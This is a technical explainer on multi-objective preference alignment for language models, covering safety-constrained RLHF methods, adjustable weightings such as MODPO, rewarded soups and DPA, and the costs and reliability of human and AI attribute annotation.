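A chatbot could give an occasional dangerous answer and still meet the limit on average harm by answering most prompts with extreme caution. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, two responses have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average, −2.5, meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe.

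This also happens in practice. When Peng and colleagues tested the model that Dai and colleagues released, its average harm score was −12.50, but 9.4% of its responses still scored above zero.

The paper's method, RePO, replaces $C$ in the penalty with $\max(C, 0)$. Safe responses now count as zero however cautious they are, so the average in the example becomes 2.5 and there is still a violation to correct. The multiplier never falls, but it is capped. In decision-analysis terms, RePO gives harmlessness a nonlinear utility function that is flat once a response is safe.

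| Starting model | Training | Safe by harm score | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Imitation only | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO also raised the average helpfulness score slightly on both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. The harm-score column overstates RePO's safety, because the same harm model was used to train the RePO policies. GPT-4 judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses to be still unsafe, but it judged a partly different set of prompts, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

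RePO doesn't guarantee that every response is safe, either. With any finite penalty, the formula for the best policy gives some probability to every response the starting policy could produce. The harm score can also be wrong. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the harm models gave about one in seven test responses scores with the wrong sign.

Chittepu and colleagues describe two other ways to tighten the limit, both from their own earlier work. HC-RLHF requires a statistical guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the policy meets its limit, so a lucky sample of responses isn't enough. RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. Under the simplest such constraint, the share of responses above any given level of harm must be no larger than in a reference distribution. This prevents many very safe answers from offsetting a few very harmful ones.

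Their 2026 method, LARA, goes back to a limit on the average but needs no policy training. It works at *decoding time*, when the model is already in use. The system samples several responses from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. To choose $\lambda$ for a limit $\tau$, LARA minimises

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{(R(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y))/\beta}\Big] + \lambda \tau$$

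on a small set of calibration prompts. The slope of $g$ at $\lambda$ is $\tau$ minus the average harm score of the best policy for that $\lambda$. Since that average can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, a binary search finds the point where it equals the limit. For Llama-3.2-3B this was 0.6. Lower values broke the limit, and higher ones gave up helpfulness for nothing.

With LARA, a developer who wants a stricter limit only has to repeat the search, but every answer requires several samples, and Safe RLHF still achieved the better trade-off in Chittepu and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave nearly the same ratings at $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.6 and 2. The researchers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two dedicated scoring models. That looks like a halo effect, but the scoring models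 may instead exaggerate a difference that few readers would notice.

### A separate policy for each weighting

A safety limit still gives every user the same trade-off. One way to offer a choice is to train a separate policy for each weighting, as Wu and colleagues did for short, medium and long answers, but the number of policies grows quickly as attributes are added. If weights change in steps of 0.2, two attributes allow 6 weightings, and the five attributes in HelpSteer allow 126.

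Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, make each policy cheaper to train. Their method, MODPO, extends DPO to a weighted sum. It writes the weighted sum in terms of the best policy, as DPO does with a single reward, then solves for one attribute's reward and fits it to the comparisons on that attribute. With two attributes, and comparisons on the first, the loss is

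$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right] - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big]\right).$$

With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, this is the ordinary DPO loss. The second bracket corrects for the other attribute, using a reward model the developer trained beforehand.

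Suppose 73% of annotators find the near-fasting plan more helpful than the slower plan, which corresponds to a one-point gap in helpfulness, and the harmlessness model scores the near-fasting plan two points lower. With equal weights, the second bracket adds 2 to the total inside $\sigma$. The average loss is lowest when that total equals the annotators' one-point gap, so the first part must be −1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy must therefore cut the odds of the near-fasting plan against the slower one by a factor of 2.7, even though most annotators found it more helpful. Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum would have the same target odds.

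Training one MODPO policy took 4.0 GPU hours on a safety task, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. On Wu and colleagues' question-answering task, it took 9.4 GPU hours, compared with 34.0. MODPO's trade-offs between objectives were about as good as those from reinforcement learning, or better. However, no people judged the results, and the reward models used in training also scored the question-answering results.

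### One set of models for every weighting

*Rewarded soups* avoid training for each weighting. As Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, a developer trains one policy for each attribute. When a user picks weights, the system averages the policies' parameters in those proportions:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \theta_k.$$

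This is a shortcut. If the single-attribute policies are fully trained, it follows from the earlier formula for $\pi^*$ that the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

$$\pi_1(y \mid x)^{w_1}\, \pi_2(y \mid x)^{w_2} \cdots \pi_K(y \mid x)^{w_K}.$$

Suppose the near-fasting plan and the slower plan are the only two possible answers. The helpfulness policy gives the near-fasting plan 80% of the time, and the harmlessness policy gives it 5% of the time. With equal weights, the formula gives it 31% of the time. A network's outputs don't change in proportion to its parameters, so a network made by averaging the two policies' parameters may not match that 31%. Zhou and colleagues built such averaged networks, called soups, from DPO-trained policies, and these consistently did worse than MODPO.

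Another option is to train one policy that reads the user's preferences from the prompt. *MetaAligner*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, describes Rewards-in-Context as a method of this kind. The developer writes each response's attribute scores into its prompt and fine-tunes the model by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x, \mathbf{r}(x,y))$. Users later write in the scores they want, but those scores may be impossible to achieve together. Wang and colleagues make this objection to SteerLM, an earlier method that works the same way. A user might ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, but such a summary may not exist, and the model has never learned how to respond to impossible combinations.

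In Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), the user gives a direction instead of a target. Given the direction (0.8, −0.6), the model tries to maximise 0.8 times helpfulness minus 0.6 times verbosity, and some response always scores highest on that measure. In this example, DPA's summary of the play had 140 characters, while a DPO-trained model's had 869. The user can also decide whether verbosity counts for or against a response by changing the sign of the second number.

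To train DPA, the researchers first fitted a reward model to HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they drew five directions at random, sampled 16 responses for each direction, and kept the response with the highest weighted score. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these responses, with the direction stated in the prompt, and ran the procedure four times. When scored by their own reward model, DPA offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than SteerLM or the DPO-trained model. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with the DPO-trained model.

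These methods differ in how much work a change requires:

| Method | If the weights change | If somebody adds an attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a weighted sum | Train a new policy | Train a reward model for it, then retrain every policy |
| MODPO | Train a new policy, without reinforcement learning | Train a reward model for it, then retrain every policy |
| Rewarded soups | Average the parameters again | Train one more policy |
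| Rewards-in-Context | Change the scores in the prompt | Score the training responses on it, then retrain the policy |
| DPA | Change the direction in the prompt | Extend the reward model, then retrain the policy |

DPA's prompts work reliably only for directions like those in training, which ranged from helpfulness alone to equal weight on helpfulness and brevity. To handle a new attribute, every method in the table also needs annotations of it or some other way to score it.

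### How many policies are enough

A developer may not need a separate policy for every weighting. In the diet example, three answers are enough to cover every weighting. The warning has the highest total when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.5, the slower plan when it is between 0.5 and 0.67, and the near-fasting plan when it is above 0.67.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for such small sets, which they call portfolios. Their algorithm, PALM, trains a policy for one weighting at a time and skips any weighting that an existing policy serves well. This check doesn't require training a new policy, because the best possible total at an intermediate weighting is never higher than a straight line between the best totals on either side. Suppose the best total is 2.0 with all the weight on helpfulness and 1.8 with all of it on harmlessness. With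 equal weights, no policy can exceed 1.9, so an existing policy that scores 1.85 there is within 0.05 of the best. At the end, PALM discards policies that the others make redundant.

Across four tests, Kim and colleagues' largest reported portfolios had three to six policies. One test used four of ArmoRM's 19 attribute outputs and considered 14,911 weightings. PALM trained policies for 11 or 12 of those weightings and kept five policies. Its portfolios usually had smaller worst-case losses than equally large sets of policies with evenly spaced or random weights. Their losses were only moderately larger when the researchers tested them on weightings of all 19 outputs, as expected if many of the outputs overlap.

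These small numbers are an empirical finding about particular rewards. Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on portfolio size,

$$|P| \le d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1},$$

where $d$ is the number of attributes and $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set the tolerance. With both set to 0.1, the bound is about 280 policies for two attributes and 11 million for four.

Evenly spaced weights can produce redundant policies. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the policy with equal weights gave almost the same answer as one with all its weight on a single reward. A policy with PALM's weights, 0.70 and 0.30, gave a clearly different answer.

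### When the prompts cause the conflict

All of these methods look for good points on a Pareto front, and the front depends on what the model can learn from its training data. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the prompts cause much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness. A typical safety prompt asks only for something harmful. The safe response is a refusal, which scores badly on helpfulness, so the model learns that safe answers are unhelpful.

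Sampling more responses, the first approach tested, didn't solve the problem. On safety prompts, more than 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and going from 16 to 64 samples per prompt didn't improve the distribution of scores. Policies trained on the best and worst of these samples, together with ordinary helpfulness data, were harmless more than 99% of the time, but their helpfulness win rate stayed at 53% to 54% regardless of the number of samples.

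The MORA method rewrites the prompts. A language model merges a safety prompt with an ordinary request, so that a good response has to deal with both. A hypothetical merged prompt might ask how to poison a neighbour's dog and which garden plants are dangerous to pets. The best response would refuse the first part and answer the second fully. MORA writes several versions of each merged prompt and samples responses to all of them. It keeps the version with the largest reward gap between the best acceptable response and the worst unacceptable one, and uses those two responses for DPO training.

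| Training (Llama 3) | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Soups of DPO policies | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA used 5,856 newly written examples in place of the pure safety data, so the table compares different data as well as different methods. In a second, more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added up to 5,000 merged ones. Helpfulness rose steadily to a win rate of 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%.

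This supports a narrower claim than the one the researchers make. They measured harmlessness on requests for harmful content and helpfulness on a separate set of ordinary instructions, so no single response had to be both harmless and helpful. A model can do well on both measures by recognising which kind of request it has received. Models seem to learn that distinction better from merged prompts than from pure safety prompts. But merged prompts don't remove the conflict in a request such as the one about losing ten kilograms in two weeks, where the help the user wants is dangerous.

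### What adjustable weights leave out

Limits and weights act only on attributes that someone has already scored. If tone was not scored, a gentle and a contemptuous version of the same diet plan get the same total under every weighting, so a user who cares about tone has no weight to adjust.

The other methods let users reweight the attributes on the list but not add new ones. MetaAligner is a partial exception. It is a separate model that rewrites another model's responses to improve them on whatever attributes the prompt describes in words, including new ones. Yang and colleagues report that it improved responses on six attributes absent from its training. GPT-4 judged the responses, so the result shows that the rewrites fit GPT-4's interpretation of the new attributes, which might differ from people's.

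## What attribute annotation costs

Every method described so far needs scores on each attribute. Before anyone rates a response, a project has to pay to define the attributes, write instructions, and find and train annotators. The remaining cost grows with the dataset, because annotators have to read each response and judge it on every attribute. Several annotators often rate the same response, and the project then discards some of the ratings. Projects have to repeat much of this work when models improve.

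### The price of one kept example

For the part that grows with the dataset, the cost $c$ of one finished example is

$$c = \frac{n\, w\, (t_0 + t_1 + \dots + t_K)}{s}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of annotators whose judgements end up in the example, and $w$ is their hourly pay. The variable $t_0$ is the time to read and check a response, $t_k$ is the time to decide on attribute $k$, and $s$ is the share of paid judgements that the project keeps.

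Annotating the 21,362 responses in HelpSteer2 would cost about $211,000, assuming an annotator earns $16.50 an hour, takes three and a half minutes to read and check a response, and needs half a minute for each of the five ratings. One annotator's judgement of a response then takes six minutes and costs $1.65. HelpSteer2 kept three judgements per response and discarded about half of all those it collected, so each finished response costs 3 × $1.65 / 0.5 = $9.90.

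On the same assumptions, rating only overall quality would take four minutes, so rating five attributes takes 50% longer. If reading took only half a minute, five ratings would take three times as long as one.

Wang and colleagues report an average of 3.41 annotators per response for HelpSteer2, but using that figure for $n$ would count some discarded judgements twice, once in $n$ and once in $s$. They assigned three annotators to each response and added two more if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, so the average implies that about one response in five needed the extra pair.

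The example also leaves out quality control, in which at least two people reviewed each annotation. If each review took two minutes at the same pay, the cost would rise to $16.50 per response, or about $352,000 for the dataset.

### More annotators, each doing less

The three HelpSteer datasets needed more and more people:

| Dataset | Annotators | Judgements per example | Examples kept | Kept judgements per annotator |
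|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | About 200 | 1 | 37,120 responses | 186 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | 3.41 on average | 21,362 responses | 64 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 3 to 5 | 40,476 comparisons | 19 |

The last column matters because every annotator needs training, however little work they go on to do. Wang and colleagues report that annotators for the original HelpSteer completed preliminary assignments, including an English test, and then a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses. For 200 people, that makes 7,000 practice ratings, equal to nearly a fifth of the number in the finished dataset. If the annotators of the later datasets had taken the same test, their practice ratings would have equalled more than half the number of kept judgements in HelpSteer2 and almost twice the number in HelpSteer3-Preference.

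Selecting annotators also takes researchers' time. Wu and colleagues read about 70 entries to a qualifying task, each with five annotated questions, and chose 15 workers.

HelpSteer3-Preference needed so many people partly because it covers science, programming and 13 languages besides English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience as a software engineer for the code, and fluency for the other languages. They also had more to read. An average conversation and its two candidate responses total about 6,000 characters, compared with 3,700 in HelpSteer2-Preference. Reading 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, takes about four minutes, and annotators must then judge the responses.

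Rating the attributes may have been the quickest part of the annotators' work. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators rate each response on five attributes, then explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words and their final preference in another 10 to 50. If everybody followed these instructions, each annotator wrote at least 110 words per comparison of two responses. With three judgements kept for each comparison, that comes to at least 13 million words of explanation for the whole dataset.

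Some of this time produced no usable data. Annotators had to skip any task that contained personal information, asked for medical or legal advice, or depended on recent news, and they had to read a task to know whether to skip it. If even one annotator decided that neither response was valid, the researchers dropped the comparison, including the other annotators' work on it.

Datasets also go out of date quickly. NVIDIA released the original HelpSteer in November 2023 and HelpSteer3-Preference in March 2025. The researchers collected new data because older datasets pair simple prompts with responses from weak models, while people now use language models for long programming tasks and in many languages. The old ratings are still correct for the old responses, but a newer policy makes different mistakes, and a reward model must be trained on examples of those.

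### What annotators earn

Hourly pay varies widely. Wu and colleagues' figure of $16.50 an hour dates from 2023. Scale AI, which supplied most of NVIDIA's annotators, bases pay on the project, the expertise needed and the local cost of living. The company Translated, which supplied the annotators for other languages, promises at least the local minimum wage.

More recent figures come mostly from job adverts. The front page of the job board AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), gave a median of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. The site's page for programmers, *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026), gave a median of $60 an hour for people who evaluate code. At that rate, the HelpSteer2 example would cost $36 per response and about $769,000 for the dataset.

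Experts can cost much more. For work in law, medicine and finance, *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs lists one platform that typically advertises $24 an hour and another that advertises $300. *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions a radiologist who reportedly earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

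These figures are only a rough guide to what attribute annotation costs, because the adverts cover many kinds of AI training work, the job board may earn a commission when people sign up, and a developer also pays the platform's margin. But they show that adding an attribute only an expert can judge, such as legal accuracy, can raise the cost more than adding several that anyone can judge.

Annotators can have projects stop suddenly or start at short notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former content marketer called Katya. She found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. One project, which involved writing ideal answers and grading criteria, stopped two days after she joined. In the next, she judged chatbot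 conversations on attributes such as instruction following and suitable tone. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and training was due to start 45 minutes after she signed.

### Whether attributes take longer to judge

Wu and colleagues report that marking faults by type cost no more than asking for overall preferences. Each task took about six minutes and cost about $1.65 per example. The researchers paid the same rates for both tasks ($1.50, plus $0.30 if there were three or more passages to read), so only the equal times are evidence that the tasks take similar effort.

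But an example in the fault-marking task was one response, while an example in the preference task was four responses to the same question, which the annotator compared in all six possible pairs. Marking faults therefore cost $1.65 per response, and giving preferences cost $0.41.

Attribute annotation looks better when the comparison is per label instead of per response. On the training questions, each format cost about $4,700. Fault marking gave the researchers 15,438 labelled sub-sentences and 5,011 labelled sentences, plus a corrected version of every response, which the annotators wrote within the same six minutes. The preferences gave 14,981 comparisons after the researchers removed ties. Those comparisons also overlap, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will nearly always prefer A to C.

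In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured how long people took to judge AI-generated images. They showed people 194 pairs and asked which image they preferred overall. In eight separate tasks, they asked which image was more distorted, brighter, funnier and so on. Three people judged each pair in each task and could answer "unsure". The last column of this table divides the time by the share of definite answers.

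| Question | Seconds per answer | Unsure | Seconds per definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 52.7 | 49.5% | 104 |
| Distorted | 56.1 | 31.3% | 82 |
| Bright | 18.4 | 43.6% | 33 |
| Captivating | 20.2 | 62.5% | 54 |
| Photorealistic | 19.4 | 37.5% | 31 |
| Chaotic | 24.1 | 73.9% | 92 |
| Visually compelling | 16.2 | 63.6% | 45 |
| Disturbing | 19.2 | 83.2% | 114 |
| Funny | 12.8 | 98.6% | 914 |

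Rating the eight attributes took 186.4 seconds in all, 3.5 times as long as the overall judgement. This overstates the difference, because people had to look at each pair again for every question. The question about humour took 12.8 seconds including the time spent looking, so looking took at most that long. If looking takes equally long for every question, asking all eight together would save at most seven times 12.8 seconds, leaving a total of at least 96.8 seconds, or 1.8 times as long as the overall judgement.

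The result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that annotation took equal time across formats. Their annotators had to read a question and several Wikipedia passages for every task, so $t_0$ was large and the format made little difference. With images, $t_0$ is small, so each extra question adds noticeably to the total time.

Annotation time also depends on which attributes a project chooses. Six of the eight took less time per definite answer than the overall preference, but humour took 15 minutes per definite answer because people hardly ever saw a difference. An "unsure" answer can still be useful, since it may mean that neither image is funny. These figures come from image pairs on which two reward models disagreed, so they might differ for other images.

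### Labels from a language model

AI labels avoid most of these costs, and datasets that use them can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues report that UltraFeedback has 240,000 samples, more than ten times the size of HelpSteer2, and describe NVIDIA's procedure as too demanding to scale up easily.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers in 2022. An AI-generated comparison costs $0.0102 for chatbot conversations and $0.0194 for summaries. The AI price covers both the text and 32 judgements of each pair by Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model. For the simpler task of deciding whether TikTok comments are hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives a cost of $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label.

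At Banerjee and colleagues' price for conversations, relabelling HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs would cost about $109. A separate pass for each of the five attributes would cost about $545, compared with $211,000 in the earlier example. Asking for all five ratings at once would be cheaper, but the model might then show something like the halo effect, giving a response similar ratings on every attribute.

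AI labels still depend on human preparation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI judges almost the same guidelines as its human annotators and included up to eight labelled comparisons in each request as examples. People had to write those guidelines and check those examples, so AI labels reduce the cost of each judgement but not the cost of deciding what to ask.

OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to develop competitors is another constraint, and NVIDIA was cautious about it with responses as well as labels. For HelpSteer2, the researchers took users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from their own model. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they used responses from 17 models that allow commercial use, two of them under a special contract with Mistral. A developer can similarly use an open-weight model as the judge if its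 licence permits this.

### Whether AI labels match people's

AI judges have known biases. They can favour whichever response comes first, and GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model can learn such biases from the labels and pass them on to the policy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* adds that GPT-4 chose the better response on only 86.0% of RewardBench's questions, so a dataset labelled by GPT-4 contains many plain errors. (GPT-4 is now an old model, and stronger judges should make fewer of them.)

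Repeating a judgement removes some of these problems. Banerjee and colleagues put the two responses in random order for each of the 32 judgements and took the majority verdict, which should cancel out a bias towards the first response. On average, 91.9% of the judgements on a pair of chatbot responses agreed with the majority. This agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If it is biased towards long answers, that bias will probably affect all 32 judgements, whereas three people may have different biases.

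To compare an AI judge with people, two of the researchers each judged 50 pairs of chatbot responses and 50 pairs of summaries that the AI had also compared. The table shows how often they agreed, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Who agreed | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| The AI judge and one researcher | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
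| The AI judge and the other researcher | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

The AI judge agreed with each researcher about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But with only 50 pairs, each percentage could easily be off by 12 points or so. The judge in the table is gpt-oss-20b, which evaluated the finished policies, not Qwen-3-32B, which labelled the training data. The researchers also compared whole responses, so we can't tell from these figures whether an AI judge is better at rating correctness than coherence.

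Attributes may differ, since the AI ratings in the ENCORE experiments predicted people's preferences much better for some safety rules than for others. Expert subjects may be even harder for AI to rate. In 2025, NVIDIA's researchers knew of no evidence on how well a language model playing a specialist matches a real one. They noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, even though they had the strongest models.

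A developer could test this by having people and an AI judge rate the same responses, then calculating kappa for each attribute, both among the people and between the people and the AI. At $1.65 per judgement, three people's ratings of 500 responses would cost $2,475, just over 1% of the estimated price of HelpSteer2. The developer could then buy human ratings only for the attributes on which the AI judge does badly.

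## Whether attribute detail improves a model for the same money

Every extra rating on a response leaves less money for rating other responses. Under the earlier assumptions about HelpSteer2, collecting five ratings on each of its 21,362 responses costs as much as collecting one overall rating on each of about 32,000 responses. Attribute detail is worth paying for if it produces a better model than the extra responses would, or one with abilities that overall ratings can't provide. Few experiments compare the two options directly, and their results are mixed.

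### The case for detail

Attribute ratings can carry more information than a choice between two responses. The choice gives at most one bit, the information in a single yes/no answer, while five ratings on a five-point scale could give up to 11.6 bits per response ($\log_2 5^5$). The real figure is far lower because the ratings contain errors and overlap heavily. Still, attribute ratings can show directly why one response is better, which a reward model would otherwise have to infer from many overall preferences.

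Concrete questions may also be easier to answer, as the higher agreement on separate questions in Safe RLHF suggests. MultiPref, another dataset of human comparisons, gives weaker support. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has four annotations for each pair of responses, covering overall preference, helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of pairs for overall preference and 42.8% for helpfulness, so the narrower question barely reduced disagreement. All the annotators agreed on harmlessness in 87% of cases, perhaps because few responses were harmful.

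### Attributes in place of an overall score

Collins and colleagues, whose timings of image judgements appear in the previous section, also tested whether attributes improve a reward model. They used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion generated from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a purpose, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide. They averaged these ratings and divided the images into good and bad.

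All the reward models started from the same embeddings, which are lists of numbers that existing networks produce to describe an image and its prompt. One kind of model predicted good or bad directly from them. The attribute models first predicted up to 12 attributes, then combined the predictions in a weighted sum.

Eight of the attributes described the image itself, such as whether it was photorealistic, chaotic or funny. The other four described how well it matched the nouns, adjectives, verbs and relations in the prompt. AI systems supplied all the labels. PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, labeled the first eight attributes. For the other four, a tool called VQ² turned the prompt into questions and checked the answers against the image. For the prompt "a black apple and a green backpack", one question might be what fruit is in the picture.

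Collins and colleagues measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing would give 0.5. No model scored above 0.70. With the same number of training images, the direct models predicted people's ratings better than the attribute models did.

At equal cost, the attribute models did even worse. The researchers assumed that every label costs the same, which makes 12 attributes 12 times as expensive as one overall score. This probably overstates the cost, since people took only 3.5 times as long to judge eight attributes as to give one overall judgement. But a lower estimate wouldn't change which models did better, because the attribute models did worse even when the cost of their extra labels was ignored.

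The attribute models did worse than the direct models despite having more labels, since they also used the overall scores to fit their final weights. The likely reason is that an image could affect the final score only through its predicted attributes. If people liked its composition, for example, the score could not reflect that. The attributes were therefore a poor replacement for the overall score, but they might still be a useful addition to it. SMORM, the language reward model described earlier, predicts attributes alongside an overall output instead of calculating that output from them, and its overall output did improve.

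Several of the attributes may also have been irrelevant. The researchers chose the eight image attributes partly for variety, and most of the weight in the fitted sum went to the four that measured how well the image matched the prompt.

Collins and colleagues then checked whether the difference mattered for choosing new images. Their timing study used image pairs on which a direct model and the 12-attribute model strongly disagreed. In the overall judgements, the direct model's choice won 25.6% of the votes and the attribute model's choice 24.9%, and the rest were "unsure". The direct model's earlier advantage had disappeared, leaving the two models about even.

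### When the right attributes are known

The researchers offered several explanations for the result. Averaging the ratings mixed different purposes, even though a photorealistic owl may suit a slide better than a T-shirt. PaLI's labels may not match people's. A weighted sum may be too simple, or the attributes may add nothing to an overall score. The researchers also didn't know which attributes people had considered, so they ran a second experiment in which they knew this.

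This experiment used an artificial target instead of human ratings. A decision tree labelled each image good or bad by checking whether PaLI classified it as photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic, so these three attributes fully determined the target.

Models that learned those three attributes did better than models trained on the target alone. Adding the other image attributes made little difference. Training only on attributes outside the tree caused a "dramatic drop" in performance, even though those attributes included "captivating", which is close to "visually compelling" and received weight in the fitted sum.

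The right attributes help here because separate labels show which of the three checks an image failed, which the single label "bad" doesn't. The target may also have suited a weighted sum unusually well. Suppose an image is good if it is photorealistic, compelling and not chaotic, and bad otherwise. If being photorealistic and being compelling each add a point and being chaotic subtracts one, every good image scores 2 and every bad image scores at most 1. People's preferences may not follow such a simple rule.

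The experiment also matched the models by number of images rather than by labelling cost. If every label costs the same, labelling three attributes costs at least three times as much as labelling the target alone. The attributes would be worth the money only if the attribute model outperformed a direct model trained on three times as many images.

Both experiments used images, AI labels, fixed embeddings and a weighted sum. A language model that updates its internal representations while training on human ratings might make better use of attributes.

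### Helpfulness alone or all five attributes

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2's ratings to train one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness alone and another on all five attributes. The table gives both models' RewardBench scores.

| Ratings used | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
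| All five | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

The five-attribute model lost even though the researchers used RewardBench itself to choose how to combine its five outputs into one score. They tried every combination of weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, about four million in all, and kept the one that scored highest. One of those combinations used helpfulness alone, so the model's helpfulness output can't have scored above 92.4 by itself either, and learning the other four attributes evidently didn't improve it.

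But a gap of 0.6 points is small, about 18 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts if all count equally. The sampling error on a single score is about half a point. *ResponseRank* reports a gain of the same size on RewardBench from a different training method, and a gain that large would arise by chance about 41% of the time if the method made no difference. Wang and colleagues also picked each model's learning rate and checkpoint by its RewardBench score, so each result is the best of about a dozen candidates.

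RewardBench may be the wrong test of whether attribute detail helps. It scores reward models only on whether they pick the better response overall, which is close to what a helpfulness rating measures. Being able to detect that a response is correct but too long does not in itself raise a model's score.

Leaving out four attributes also saved no money here, because the same annotators had rated all five. Thinking about correctness and coherence may have made their helpfulness ratings more accurate, so a project that asked only about helpfulness might get less accurate ratings. The result suggests that the extra ratings added little as training data, but asking for them may still have been useful.

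The annotators' written reasons for their preferences suggest why the extra ratings added little. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify what the reasons discussed. It found helpfulness in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, coherence in 30.3%, verbosity in 23.6% and complexity in 8.0%. Annotators spend time rating complexity, but it seldom determines which response they prefer.

The best model used a second annotation format instead of more attributes. Training on helpfulness ratings and then on overall preferences gave the 93.7 reported earlier. Moving the parameters further in the direction of the second stage's change, by a distance chosen through a search, raised the score to 94.1. Both scores required two sets of annotations, so they don't provide a comparison at equal cost.

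More detail did not help in another of their experiments. Models that learned to write out the annotators' reasons before giving a verdict scored 88.1, while a model that learned only to give the verdict scored 90.0.

### A return to overall preferences

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, records overall preferences, each with a written reason of one or two sentences. Its ordinary reward models learn only from the preferences. Under the guidelines described in the previous section, annotators still rate five attributes before giving a preference. Those guidelines build on the ones for HelpSteer2-Preference, which also tell annotators to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. These instructions make the overall question more concrete without adding labels to the training data.

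The new dataset doesn't test whether attribute ratings would have been better, but it shows how much depends on which examples a project pays for. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports these RM-Bench scores for one Llama model trained on different parts of the data:

| Training data | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% |
| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4% |
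| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% |

Annotating five times as many comparisons lowered the score by four points. The multilingual data apparently did so well because the resulting model was less biased toward long responses. RM-Bench and RewardBench scores aren't directly comparable, but these differences are much larger than the 0.6-point gap between one rating and five.

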